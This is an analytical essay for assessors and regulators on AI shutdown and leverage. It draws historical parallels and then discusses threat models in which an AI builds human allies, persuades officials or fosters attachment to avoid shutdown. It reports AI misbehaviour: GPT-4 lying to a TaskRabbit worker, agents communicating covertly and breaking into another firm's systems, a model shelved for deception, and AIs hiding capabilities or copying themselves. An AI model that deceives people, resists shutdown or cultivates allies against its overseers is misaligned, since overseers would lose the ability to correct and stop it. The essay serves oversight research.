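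The Civil War gave some enslaved people a better option. On 24 May 1861, three enslaved men who had been working on Confederate defences reached a Union fort in Virginia. General Benjamin Butler refused to return them, called them "contraband of war" and put them to work. About 900 people had followed by the end of July. Du Bois called the wider movement a general strike. He estimated that perhaps half a million people moved their labour from the planters to the Union, and he argued that the 200,000 who eventually served as Union soldiers decided the war.

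The South had needed these workers before the war too, but the war gave them somewhere to go. Each departure also took a worker from the Confederate army and gave one to the Union army.

The historian James Oakes, in *DuBois's "General Strike"*, accepts the central claim but adds that the North also won for other reasons. He points out that most of these strikes took place in areas the Union army had occupied. Du Bois wrote that for every person who escaped, ten remained on plantations the army could not reach. His total implies closer to seven, but on either figure most people had no safe way to leave.

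Du Bois thought that the arrival of so many people escaping slavery forced a reluctant government to free them. Oakes argues that the government was not so reluctant, because Republican politicians had long predicted these escapes and Lincoln's cabinet approved Butler's decision within days. If Oakes is right, the workers' success depended even more on having a powerful ally who wanted the same thing.

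Emancipation did not turn freed people's economic importance into power. Mississippi History Now's *Cotton and the Civil War* describes how Union officials in the Mississippi Valley sent them to work on abandoned plantations for $10 a month and forbade them to leave without a pass. Employers may have cheated as many as two-thirds of them out of their wages in 1864. After the war, white Southerners kept the land. By 1870 the region was producing more cotton than in 1860, and the federal government wanted the export income to help pay its debts. The country still needed these workers, but most of them remained poor and had little say over their work. Weber's argument fits the years after slavery as well as the years before the war.

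### The Confederacy's cotton embargo

The Confederate government tried to use the same cotton to put pressure on Britain. Before the war, the American South supplied 77% of the 800 million pounds of cotton that Britain used each year. Confederate leaders expected that a shortage would force Britain to recognise the Confederacy and intervene on its side.

American Heritage magazine reports that President Jefferson Davis and almost all of his people supported an informal cotton embargo. Mississippi History Now reports that Southerners burned about 2.5 million bales to make cotton scarce. Exports to Europe fell from 3 million bales in 1860 to a few thousand.

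But British merchants had bought heavily from several large harvests and had built up about a million bales of cotton in case of war. These stocks gave buyers time to find other sellers, and the shortage did not cripple British mills until late 1862. By then, Britain was urging other countries to grow more. Brazil's exports rose from 12,000 to 60,000 tons a year during the 1860s, and India's production grew by 70%, according to the American Battlefield Trust's *Cotton is King*.

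The shortage still did damage. The price of cotton rose from 10 cents a pound in 1860 to as much as $1.89 in 1863–64, and many textile workers lost their jobs. *International Diplomacy*, part of an American history textbook, describes Britain as leaning towards recognizing the Confederacy at the worst point in 1862. Britain held back, and recognition would probably have drawn it into a war with the United States.

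The size of the supplier's demand mattered as much as the buyer's dependence. Buyers will give in to a supplier only if that does them less harm than going without. Britain was willing to pay almost 19 times the old price for cotton, but not to go to war for it. An AI company that its customers can't easily replace could probably raise its prices a good deal, but it would find it much harder to make a government abandon a law that voters cared about.

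*"Wrap the World In Fire," Part III*, an essay on Confederate foreign policy, says that most British people resented the Confederacy's attempt to coerce them. The Economist could not believe that Southerners expected Britain to interfere for the sake of cotton.

Selling cotton did more for the Confederacy than withholding it. Ships that got through the Union's naval blockade could earn profits of 300% to 500% on one voyage, and they brought back British weapons. British manufacturers supplied an estimated 600,000 pieces of equipment during the war. When Southerners burned cotton, they lost the chance to trade it for rifles. Any supplier that depends on its sales gives up income it needs when it stops selling to put pressure on buyers.

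### The air traffic controllers' strike of 1981

American air traffic controllers had an advantage over the cotton growers because no one could stockpile their work. They worked for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and most belonged to a union, the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization. In 1981 the union demanded a $10,000 raise for every controller, a 32-hour week and better pensions. On 3 August about 13,000 of the country's roughly 17,000 controllers walked out.

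Federal law forbade the air traffic controllers to strike. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return to work, and about 1,300 did. On 5 August he dismissed 11,345 others and banned them from working for the FAA again. The union lost its right to represent controllers that October. President Clinton ended the hiring ban in 1993.

The FAA had prepared for a strike. It staffed the control towers with about 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had stayed at work and 900 military controllers. It also ordered airlines to cut their schedules so the smaller workforce had fewer planes to handle. Busy airports lost about half of their flights at first, but within days airlines were flying most of their normal schedule. It helped that pilots kept working. If they had declared the system unsafe and refused to fly, the replacement staff could not have kept flights running.

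The controllers were right that nobody could replace them quickly. A new controller needed years of training, and the FAA took closer to ten years than the promised two to get staffing back to normal. But they wrongly assumed that the government needed a full service. The government decided that it could manage with a reduced one, and that giving in would encourage other federal unions to strike illegally.

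A fallback therefore doesn't have to do all of an AI's work if people can reduce that work in an orderly way. A hospital that might lose its AI should decide in advance which reports can wait, as the FAA decided which flights to cancel. It should also find out whose cooperation the reduced service would need, since the pilots, though a small group, could have ruined the government's plan.

### Which conditions went with power

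| Group | Substitutes | Coordination | Armed force | Control of its own reproduction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamluks, 1250 | No equal force in Egypt | Strong | Yes | Gained after the coup | Ruled for 267 years |
| Janissaries, 1807–26 | Blocked until the sultan strengthened other troops | Strong in the capital | Yes, but outgunned by 1826 | Partial: members traded pay tickets | Blocked reform, then lost everything |
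| Enslaved workers in the South | Few for the group, many for each person | Very difficult before the war | None until the Union enlisted them | None: owners controlled even their families | Won freedom with the Union's help, but little power |
| Confederate cotton suppliers | Stored cotton, then India, Brazil and Egypt | Widespread support, with some smuggling | An army, but no threat to Britain | Partial: the crop depended on workers who could escape | Failed to win recognition |
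| US air traffic controllers, 1981 | Partial, but ready on the day | Strong: about three in four struck | None | None: the FAA chose and trained recruits | Lost their jobs |

"Reproduction" here means control over who or what replaces the group in the next generation, such as a new recruit or next year's crop.

How much others needed a group does not explain which groups gained power. Enslaved workers were probably the most necessary of the five groups and had the least power, while the Janissaries had a great deal of power when they were no longer much use in war.

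Coordination helped, and the Mamluks probably could not have taken Egypt without it. But the controllers were very well organised and still lost within two days. Weapons don't fully explain the outcomes either. The Confederacy had a large army but could not use it to put pressure on Britain, and the Janissaries still had their muskets when the sultan destroyed them.

A group's ability to stop others from preparing a substitute best fits the outcomes. The Mamluks were the only army that mattered in Egypt, and they then took control of how the country produced new soldiers. The Janissaries were safe as long as they could prevent the sultan from building up other troops. The air traffic controllers could not stop the FAA from training its supervisors, and cotton planters could not stop farmers in India from planting more cotton.

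An assessor can check contracts and data centers for the same barriers to building a substitute. An AI company might hold the only usable copy of a customer's records, or forbid customers from using its model's output to develop a rival. It might also buy so many chips that competitors can't expand. These barriers can arise even if the AI has no goals of its own.

The closest parallel to the Mamluks' control of recruitment would be an AI that helps make its own successor. The AI would have very little of that control if it only wrote some of the training software under close review, and much more if it chose the training material, graded the result and reported to people who couldn't check its judgement.

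### How far the comparison holds for AI

Five cases can't prove a rule, especially when they are well known because something dramatic happened. Historians have little to write about when a group gets a good raise every year because nobody can replace it. With so few cases, several explanations also fit. The Mamluks and Janissaries had weapons, but they also lived near the palace and faced rulers who were new to the throne. Unarmed groups can do well too, as banks have when governments rescued them.

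AI also differs from all five groups, starting with how easily people can copy it. A Mamluk took more than ten years to train, whereas a developer can start another copy of a trained model in minutes. This weakens any single copy, because the owner can delete and replace it. If every copy shares a fault, however, the replacement will behave in the same way, and the owner needs a different model. Copying would favour the AI far more if AI systems controlled the chips and their own weights, because they could then copy themselves without anyone's permission.

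Speed probably helps the AI at the beginning of a dispute. Reagan gave the strikers 48 hours to reconsider, but a similar warning could be dangerous with a hostile AI, which could use the time to copy itself elsewhere or damage the fallback. Speed also helps people if they have already tested a replacement and can switch to it at once. Otherwise they can move only as fast as their staff and procedures allow, as when the Pentagon took seven months to remove Claude.

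An AI has no family, which removes one source of pressure on it. In 1808 the sultan's bombardment started fires in Istanbul, and many rebels left the fighting to save their families and homes. The threat of poverty or prison would matter to an AI only if it interfered with the AI's goals. But the Janissaries' ties to the city also brought them allies in the fighting. An AI has no relatives, so any support would have to come from people who use it or profit from it.

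Lacking legal standing mostly weakens an AI. It can't own a data center, enforce a contract or ask a judge to stop a shutdown, whereas the dismissed controllers could at least appeal. But the company that owns the AI can do all of these things, so legal weakness limits an AI that turns against its owner much more than one whose continued use makes its owner rich.

People's main advantage over these rulers is that they can inspect an AI and retrain it. Mahmud had to send spies to coffeehouses and bathhouses to learn what his subjects were thinking. Al-Salih could not find out how his Mamluks would treat his son after his own death. A developer can read an AI's messages, test copies of it in thousands of invented situations, including a change of management, and retrain it if it behaves badly.

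This advantage depends on the tests being realistic and on somebody reading the results. An AI that recognises a test may behave well only until the test ends, and in Mohseni's model even a well-meaning AI has a reason to hide what it can do. The OpenAI agents that found a way to communicate in July 2026 were running on the company's own systems, which it was entitled to inspect. If developers come to rely on other AIs for the checking, they will be back in the position of Weber's dilettante, who depends on experts to judge whether experts can be trusted.

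## Finding out who would oppose a shutdown without being asked

Inspecting an AI is useful only if somebody will act on the findings. A regulator might have clear evidence of danger, full legal authority and a working switch, and still meet opposition from a bank that lent money for the data center, a hospital that uses the model and a finance ministry that taxes the profits. Each could want the AI left on for its own reasons, without conspiring with the AI or with the others.

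Safety researchers distinguish active loss of control, in which an AI undermines the people in charge of it, from passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). Gradual disempowerment is mostly passive loss of control across a whole society.

### How institutions could stop needing people

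*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why governments and markets serve people as well as they do. One is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other is that they can't work without people. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police officers, who may refuse an order.

In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. The economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. If firms replaced workers with AI, households would receive less income, and firms would have less reason to make what households want.

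Something similar could happen to governments. Kulveit and colleagues trace public schooling and wider political rights partly to rulers' need for skilled workers and willing soldiers. A government that taxed AI companies and relied on AI for its policing and defence would need its citizens less, so it would lose less by ignoring them.

Competition drives each step, as in Butler's *Erewhon*. A firm that requires human approval for every decision loses business to one that does not. Fewer students also train for a profession they expect AI to take over, so the pool of people who could take over from the AI starts to shrink before it can do the whole job.

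Kulveit and colleagues argue that an institution people hope to use to repair another can itself be influenced by it. People might want the government to protect workers, for instance, but businesses can influence the government. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to sway lawmakers and public opinion. An AI company could use its profits to obtain looser rules, which would bring it more profits and influence. People's habits would also change as they came to rely on AI for advice and companionship, even if no AI tried to persuade them.

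Paying everyone an income from taxes on AI would ease poverty, but it would give the government leverage over people who lived on the payments. The government would also find it harder to order a shutdown, because that would cut off the money for the payments.

Kulveit and colleagues expect that people might at first grow richer while losing influence, which they call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer afford necessities because AI had outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment would pass Mohseni's test, which is whether people are at least as well off as before AI. A regulator might still object to it, since rich people who can't stop an AI have no protection if it later turns out to be dangerous.

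The evidence that governments neglect people they don't need comes largely from countries that depend on oil. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI output, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on their citizens but do not let them vote their rulers out. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. These cases suggest that a government with its own income can refuse people a say, but they are much weaker evidence that it will take away a say people already have.

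### Whether owners and leaders would let it happen

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, points out that somebody will still own the AI. If wages disappeared, the income would go to the owners, who are people, and governments could tax and redistribute it. The few dozen people who run the leading companies and countries would also have a strong reason to notice that they were losing control. If their AIs were truthful, the AIs would warn them, and a group that small could probably agree on what to do.

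The notes therefore conclude that power will probably end up with a small elite. Their guess is that a future in which everyone loses power, even though developers have solved the technical problem of alignment, is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership is enough. They cite England's landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting in a strong position. Legal authority can also weaken without any change in the law. A British monarch may still refuse to approve a bill that Parliament has passed, but none has done so since 1708. That example partly helps the critics, though, because Parliament won its power by fighting a civil war and driving out a king rather than through gradual change.

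This disagreement may not matter much to a regulator. An elite that owned the AI would profit most from leaving it on, so the public would have lost the ability to stop it either way.

The economist Tyler Cowen questions whether people were ever in control, and thinks AIs in rival countries are unlikely to join forces against them. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi replies that the argument for gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on AIs cooperating, because owners who let their AIs act freely would beat owners who kept checking them. This seems right about the argument, but leaves open how large that advantage would be. In work where mistakes are expensive, a firm that checks its AI may do better than one that doesn't.

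Another answer is that people will keep the right to vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a special kind of company for holding AIs legally responsible, relies on voters and their representatives to deal with most forms of disempowerment. Voters can order a shutdown, but they may not want to if their pensions, medical care and monthly payments depend on the AI.

Another argument in the critical notes is that a slow problem leaves time to respond. This is true only if responding does not become more expensive in the meantime. In the earlier illustration, stopping all AI would cost 9% of a year's GDP if people could take over 40% of its work, and 13.5% if they could take over only 10%.

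### Who would lose from a shutdown

In a shutdown, owners would lose sales, and some would go bankrupt. They can challenge the order in court and lobby against it, and they usually know more about the system than the officials who want to stop it.

Lenders are less visible potential opponents of a shutdown. They may have financed the data center and its chips, and they get their money back only if the AI keeps bringing in revenue. A bank with many such loans can tell a finance minister that a shutdown would endanger borrowers who have nothing to do with AI.

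Customers would lose a service, and some could not safely do without it. A hospital that objects for this reason is informing the regulator about the harm a shutdown would cause, and the regulator should not dismiss the objection as obstruction.

Tax authorities would lose revenue. If AI companies provided 20% of a government's income, stopping all AI for eighteen months would cost it 30% of a year's revenue while firms and banks were asking it for help. The official who signs the shutdown order may work for the government that has to make up the loss.

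Armed forces would lose speed and information in a shutdown. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that commanders may come to think it irresponsible not to use a superior AI. The military can classify the details, which makes it hard for outsiders to question what it says it needs. Its staff can also delay, as some at the Pentagon did when told to replace Claude.

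These groups have an advantage over the public because each has a lot to lose. Suppose a shutdown would cost five companies $20 billion each and spare 300 million people an expected loss of $500 each. The public would gain $150 billion and the companies would lose $100 billion, so the shutdown would be worthwhile. But each company could sensibly spend hundreds of millions of dollars fighting it, while few people would spend a weekend campaigning to avoid a $500 loss. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with large stakes organise more easily than large groups with small ones.

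With AI, the imbalance may be worse than in this example. The companies know what they would lose, but nobody knows who a future accident would harm or whether it would happen.

### Why a country may not stop alone

A government may agree that an AI is dangerous and still keep it running because a rival has one too. Suppose two countries each run an AI with a 5% chance of causing a disaster that would cost each country 40% of a year's GDP. Each AI then imposes an expected loss of 2% of GDP on each country. Suppose also that stopping its own AI would cost each country 3% of GDP.

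| What the countries do | Cost to a country that stops | Expected harm it avoids |
|---|---|---|
| It stops alone | 3% of GDP | 2% of GDP |
| Both stop | 3% of GDP | About 4% of GDP |

Each country gains if both stop and loses if it stops alone. The example leaves out the rival's military gain, which makes stopping alone even less attractive. Kulveit and colleagues fear that if only some countries limit AI, the most powerful economies will be those whose people have the least influence, so they regard national limits mostly as stopgaps.

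Rivalry matters less if a faulty AI threatens only the country that uses it, because that country gets the full benefit of stopping it. In the example, a disaster that cost 80% of GDP at home and nothing abroad would justify the country stopping on its own, because the expected harm would be 4% of GDP. Officials who cite a foreign rival as a reason not to stop should therefore have to explain which part of the danger would remain if their country stopped.

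Competition with a rival country is also a weaker reason to keep an AI running when another AI can replace it. The Pentagon gave up Claude but not military AI, so it didn't need to consider what China would do.

The same military paper suggests a bargain that would not require trust. Each country could insist that its rival keep people in control of weapons, because the rival's weapons would endanger it more if they were fully autonomous than if people commanded them. Compliance would be hard to check, because inspectors can count chips in a building far more easily than they can tell whether an officer makes a decision or just approves what the machine recommends.

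### The bank rescues of 2008

In the financial crisis of 2008, American officials had the legal power to let large banks fail, but they mostly rescued them because they feared the consequences. During and after the crisis, regulators closed hundreds of small banks, whose customers could usually move to another bank.

Lehman Brothers, a 158-year-old investment bank, was the main exception. According to CNN (2018), Bank of America refused to rescue it without government support, the British government would not let Barclays buy it, and the US government decided against another unpopular bailout. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008.

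Officials and scholars still disagree about why nobody saved Lehman Brothers. Ben Bernanke, who then led the US Federal Reserve, testified that a rescue would have been illegal. Money and Banking's *Financial Crisis* contrasts this with economist Laurence Ball's finding that Lehman had enough collateral for a loan. In VoxEU's *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, Ball attributes the decision not to rescue Lehman to politics and to officials' failure to foresee the full damage. He adds that Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson mainly made the decision, although the law gave that power only to the Federal Reserve. An assessor who identifies which body can legally order a shutdown should therefore also find out whom its leaders would consult first.

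The damage spread quickly. Savers treat money market funds much like bank accounts, and a large one that held Lehman debt failed. Investors then rushed to withdraw from similar funds, including some with sound assets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Costs of Government Interventions in Response to the Financial Crisis* (2014). The official inquiry, the FCIC, called what followed the worst market disruption in postwar American history.

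Officials rescued the insurer AIG the next day. In October, Congress authorised $700 billion for the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which replaced case-by-case rescues. The Federal Reserve's emergency loans peaked at more than $1 trillion in late 2008, according to the GAO, the US government's auditor.

How much the rescues cost depends on what one counts:

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| TARP money paid out | $444 billion |
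| Part of that paid to financial institutions | $313 billion |
| Final net cost of TARP | $31 billion |
| Net gain from TARP's support for financial institutions | $9 billion |
| Cost of all the crisis rescues, including the risk taxpayers bore | About $500 billion |

The first four figures come from CBO (2024), the budget office of the US Congress, and describe how one programme turned out. The last, equal to 3.5% of American GDP in 2009, comes from Lucas (2019), *Measuring the Cost of Bailouts*. It is much higher partly because it covers other rescues, including those of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and partly because Lucas puts a price on the risk the government took, just as free insurance on a house is worth something to the owner even if the house never burns down.

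Lucas found that the largest direct beneficiaries were the financial institutions' unsecured creditors, who had lent to them without collateral. Public anger centred on bankers, but these creditors had as much reason to want a rescue. Similarly, in a dispute over an AI company, the loudest opponent of a shutdown might not be the one with the most money at stake.

The rescues also led banks to take more risk. Duchin and Sosyura (2011), in *Did the Bailout Encourage Risk-Taking?*, compared banks that received government money with similar banks that did not. The rescued banks approved riskier loans and put 6.2% more into riskier securities, but they did not lend significantly more. Their risk of default rose by 24% relative to the other banks. Yet they looked safer on the capital ratios that regulators watched, because they had moved into riskier assets within the same official categories.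 The study left out the largest banks, so its findings may not apply to the banks that governments were least willing to let fail.

An AI company that expected an exemption from any shutdown would be similarly tempted to spend less on safety while still passing the tests that regulators track. It would also have less reason to help customers prepare a fallback, because their lack of one protects it from being shut down.

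Later reforms, including plans for winding up a failing bank, made rescues seem less certain. *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) used market prices for six of the largest American banks to estimate what investors expected. Before the crisis, prices implied only about a 5% chance that the government would let such a bank fail. The figure rose to about 10% afterwards and eventually to as much as 20%, according to the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025). Investors still put the chance of a rescue at about 87% on average, so most of them evidently doubted that a government would use its new legal powers in a crisis.

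Officials rescued banks because a failure would hurt the economy, whereas a dangerous AI might do more harm if it kept running. That difference should make a government more willing to shut down an AI than to let a bank fail. But in September 2008 the harm from letting a bank fail was immediate, while the harm from encouraging future risks was distant and uncertain. Before an accident, a government would likewise have to weigh the immediate harm of shutting down an AI against the distant and uncertain harm of leaving it running.

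### When companies and communities have said no

Companies sometimes give up income for safety. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, a few weeks before its planned release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

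OpenAI gave up some sales and let its rivals look faster. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it acknowledged that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. This is evidence against the view that competition always outweighs caution. But no customer yet relied on GPT-6.1 Astra, earlier models stayed on sale, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The delay also came only two months after the company's agents broke into another firm's systems, when a second incident could have harmed OpenAI far more than a delay would.

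Local opposition to data centers shows that the public can organise too. Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, counted $98 billion of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. In a poll that year by the news site Heatmap, only 44% of Americans said they would welcome a data center nearby. Legislators in New York and several other states have since proposed pausing construction. When technology shares fell sharply in November 2026, Reuters reported that investors were worried the Democrats' midterm victory would slow construction.

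These campaigns fit Olson's argument, because neighbours who expect noise, heavy water use or higher electricity bills have a lot to lose, live close together and know whom to blame. Most of them are objecting to a building nearby rather than to a dangerous model, and the developer may build elsewhere.

In both cases, people stopped something before anyone depended on it. When a council rejects a proposed data center, no hospital loses a service it already uses. A regulator will therefore usually find it easier to refuse permission for a new use than to withdraw it later, and should set the conditions for withdrawal while it can still easily refuse.

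### What to ask, and how to tell that opposition has won

An assessor should question each party separately and before any emergency, because a party that already faces a loss has a reason to exaggerate it.

| Party | Question | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | What would you do in the first hour after an order? | "Our lawyers would respond." |
| Lender | Could you survive if this AI earned nothing for six months? | Other borrowers would lose their credit |
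| Customer | Which work can't wait, and who last did it without the AI? | Nobody has tried |
| Tax authority | How much revenue depends on the AI, and do you have a say in the decision? | A large share, and a veto |
| Armed forces | Which operations would stop, and who outside the command has checked? | The list is secret, even from the regulator |
| National government | Would you act if a rival did not? | Only after everyone else |

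A single extended deadline proves little. The Pentagon, for example, missed its deadline for replacing Claude but finished within weeks. An extension is more worrying when it comes with no measured progress and no new date, or with the same explanation as the last one.

Exemptions need similar scrutiny. A regulator might ban 100 organisations from using an AI but exempt five of them. If those five account for 80% of its use, the ban stops at most 20%. The assessor should measure the share of use that exemptions cover and check whether any exemption has ever expired.

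Other signs appear before anyone issues an order. Officials may cancel a practice shutdown because it would disrupt customers, or ask for stronger evidence after each new incident. A review board may never have refused anything, perhaps because its members can't evaluate what they approve. The clearest sign is a regulator changing its own written conditions for a shutdown after finding that they have been met.

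## Judging whether an AI could win over the people who control the resources

Banks, hospitals and ministries might oppose a shutdown for reasons of their own. An AI with its own goals could also try to create such opposition. It would not need to seize a power plant if the plant's operators chose to keep supplying it with electricity. Most shutdown plans rely on somebody to throw a switch or sign an order, and testing the equipment does not show whether that person would do it.

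### Three accounts of how it could happen

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave an early account in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He assumes AIs no more capable than skilled people working remotely, and asks what would happen if they worked together against humanity. He estimates that the computing power needed to train the first such AI could then run several hundred million copies for about a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more machines.

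Karnofsky accepts that people could still switch off the servers, so the AIs would need property that was safe from a shutdown. Human allies could rent it for them. The authorities might not realise what it was for, because on paper it would belong to people.

His numbers depend on AIs costing far more to train than to run. He also assumes that the AIs cooperate, and he only sketches how they would reach safety. Until then, most of them would run in a few large data centers that people could cut off. He expects some AIs to cause trouble during that time, but not enough to make the world stop using AI.

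*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and several co-authors, describes a fictional AI, Agent-5, that wins over far fewer people. Agent-5 gives senior officials and a company's leaders better advice than anyone else can. Those who refuse to use it lose ground to rivals who do. It stays in its data center because it would lose more if caught escaping than it would gain by getting out. It also helps produce the evidence that officials use to judge whether it is safe.

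AI 2027 suggests that its story would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. But the scenario assumes very rapid progress, a race with China that makes leaders afraid to pause, and monitoring that relies on AIs working with Agent-5. The plot also depends on a committee voting 6–4 to keep using an earlier AI despite signs that it is deceptive. In the alternative ending, the company slows down and people stay in control.

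*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events were moving at about 70–90% of the pace the scenario described. This supports the scenario's forecast of AI progress more than its account of how officials would behave.

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, a LessWrong post, considers an AI that can influence what millions of people believe but would probably get caught if it tried to take over infrastructure. Such an AI would do best to build a movement first. Some followers might revere the AI, while others might join for the economic benefits or because they thought it would win anyway. Once enough people valued the movement, politicians would find it hard to act against the AI.

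This strategy makes sense only if AI stays at that middle level of ability for a long time and one system is well ahead of the rest. Otherwise, a rival with a faster plan would probably act first. The post rates the conditions out of ten, describing the scores as subjective. It gives 2 to whether a single dominant AI exists, and 3 each to AI's abilities to plan a long campaign and to influence beliefs. On those scores, the plan was not yet practical.

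The most relevant account depends on who can stop the AI. If three executives can, *AI 2027* fits best. If a shutdown would require a new law, the AI would have to influence voters or legislators, as in the LessWrong post. Karnofsky's account matters most when copies of the AI could run on machines that nobody is watching.

### Payment

To pay people, an AI needs money, a way to send it and a way to find workers. In 2026 AI agents began to hire people openly. RentAHuman, a website that launched in February, lets agents book people for errands and other physical tasks. A Wired reporter who signed up earned nothing and found that the jobs were largely publicity for AI companies. In San Francisco, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna a shop to run. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired staff, but Andon Labs was their legal employer.

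Some people will evidently take instructions from an AI for ordinary pay. But these agents got their tasks and money from a person or company that could take both away. A bank can also freeze an account if it knows something is wrong, but it might have no reason to look if an ally of the AI opened the account under a real name and used it to pay ordinary rent.

Favors would be harder to stop than payments. An AI could give a manager profitable ideas or make a politician's department look unusually competent without transferring any money, so an assessor who only checks for suspicious transfers would miss this.

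### Persuasion

Researchers have studied persuasion more thoroughly than the other routes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models and rated it again. The model's task was to change the participant's mind, and the average conversation lasted nine minutes.

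The average persuasive conversation moved people 9.4 points compared with a control group. The best combination of model, training and instructions would move them an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they disagreed at the start. Models were most persuasive when they used many facts. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

A small model that anyone could download became about as persuasive as a leading commercial model from 2024 once researchers added a system that picked its most convincing replies. A regulator who watches only the largest models could therefore miss a persuasive one.

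AI has also been more persuasive than skilled debaters. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn large bonuses, but AI still shifted people's views 4.6 points further than they did. Its advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. When the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

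Changing an opinion is different from getting someone to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions. In the second of its two studies, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The models and instructions that changed the most opinions did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

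Signing a petition takes a minute and risks nothing, whereas an engineer who ignored a shutdown order could lose their career. Still, the result suggests that an AI would have more success encouraging an engineer who already thought the order was a mistake than converting one who agreed with it.

Most of the persuasive effect wears off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of it remained after a month. Five to ten months after the experiment with the debaters, AI's effect on participants had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

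All these experiments paid people to sit through a conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) came closer to everyday use. The researchers invited 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to join an online platform, and 4,423 enrolled, or about one in 1,100. During the treatment period, participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. The covert persuasion had little effect on their political views.

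This is the best evidence so far against the idea that an AI could covertly change a population's views. An AI that persuades covertly can't argue as openly as the models in the other experiments did, which may explain part of the difference in results. People may also hold their political views more firmly than their views on a technical question, such as whether a data center should keep its power contract.

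Even a strong persuasive effect would change the overall vote only slightly if the AI talked to few voters. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that a chatbot raised support for an immigration policy by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Suppose 53% of voters favour shutting down an AI, and the AI talks to one voter in ten. If it lowers support among those voters by 20 points, total support falls by 2 points to 51%, which is still a majority. If only 15% of the effect remained by polling day, total support would fall by 0.3 points.

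Even brief persuasion may be enough to sway a committee that decides only once. In *AI 2027*, changing one vote would have turned the committee's 6–4 decision into a tie. An AI that officials consult every day also gets far more of their attention than a chatbot gets from the average voter. The most useful evidence would come from testing whether an AI adviser could change an experienced official's decision about the AI itself, but no experiment has done this.

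### Attachment

People may defend an AI because they have grown fond of it. OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, and some said it felt like losing a friend. Within days, OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. Users organised petitions and protests, but this time the company did not reverse its decision. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was still hundreds of thousands of people.

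The protests kept GPT-4o available for about six more months, even though newer models could do the same work. Nobody has shown that the model tried to bring this about. People liked its manner, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to listen to subscribers. Once few subscribers still used the model, the remaining users' attachment to it gave them little influence over the company. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* treats OpenAI's steps to limit exposure to GPT-4o as a sign that companies may be less willing to tolerate manipulative AI than its author had thought.

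An AI that wanted protection would need the affection of people with more power than ordinary subscribers, who can do little except complain or cancel. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which senior officials talk to Agent-5 for hours a day, and losing it would feel like losing both a laptop and a best friend. An organisation can test for this kind of attachment by taking the AI away from its senior staff for a week. If they can do their jobs but still press hard to get that particular model back, their objection is about more than lost work.

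### Deception

Someone deceived into helping an AI doesn't have to agree with it or even know that an AI is involved. In a test before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model, with researchers' help, asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to be a person with poor eyesight, and the worker helped.

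People don't seem to have become good at noticing when an AI tells them something false. In the experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the share of false claims in each conversation with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones.

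When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use invented information in the 2025 experiments, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A deceptive AI would gain more from lies that hid what it was doing than from lies meant to strengthen its arguments.

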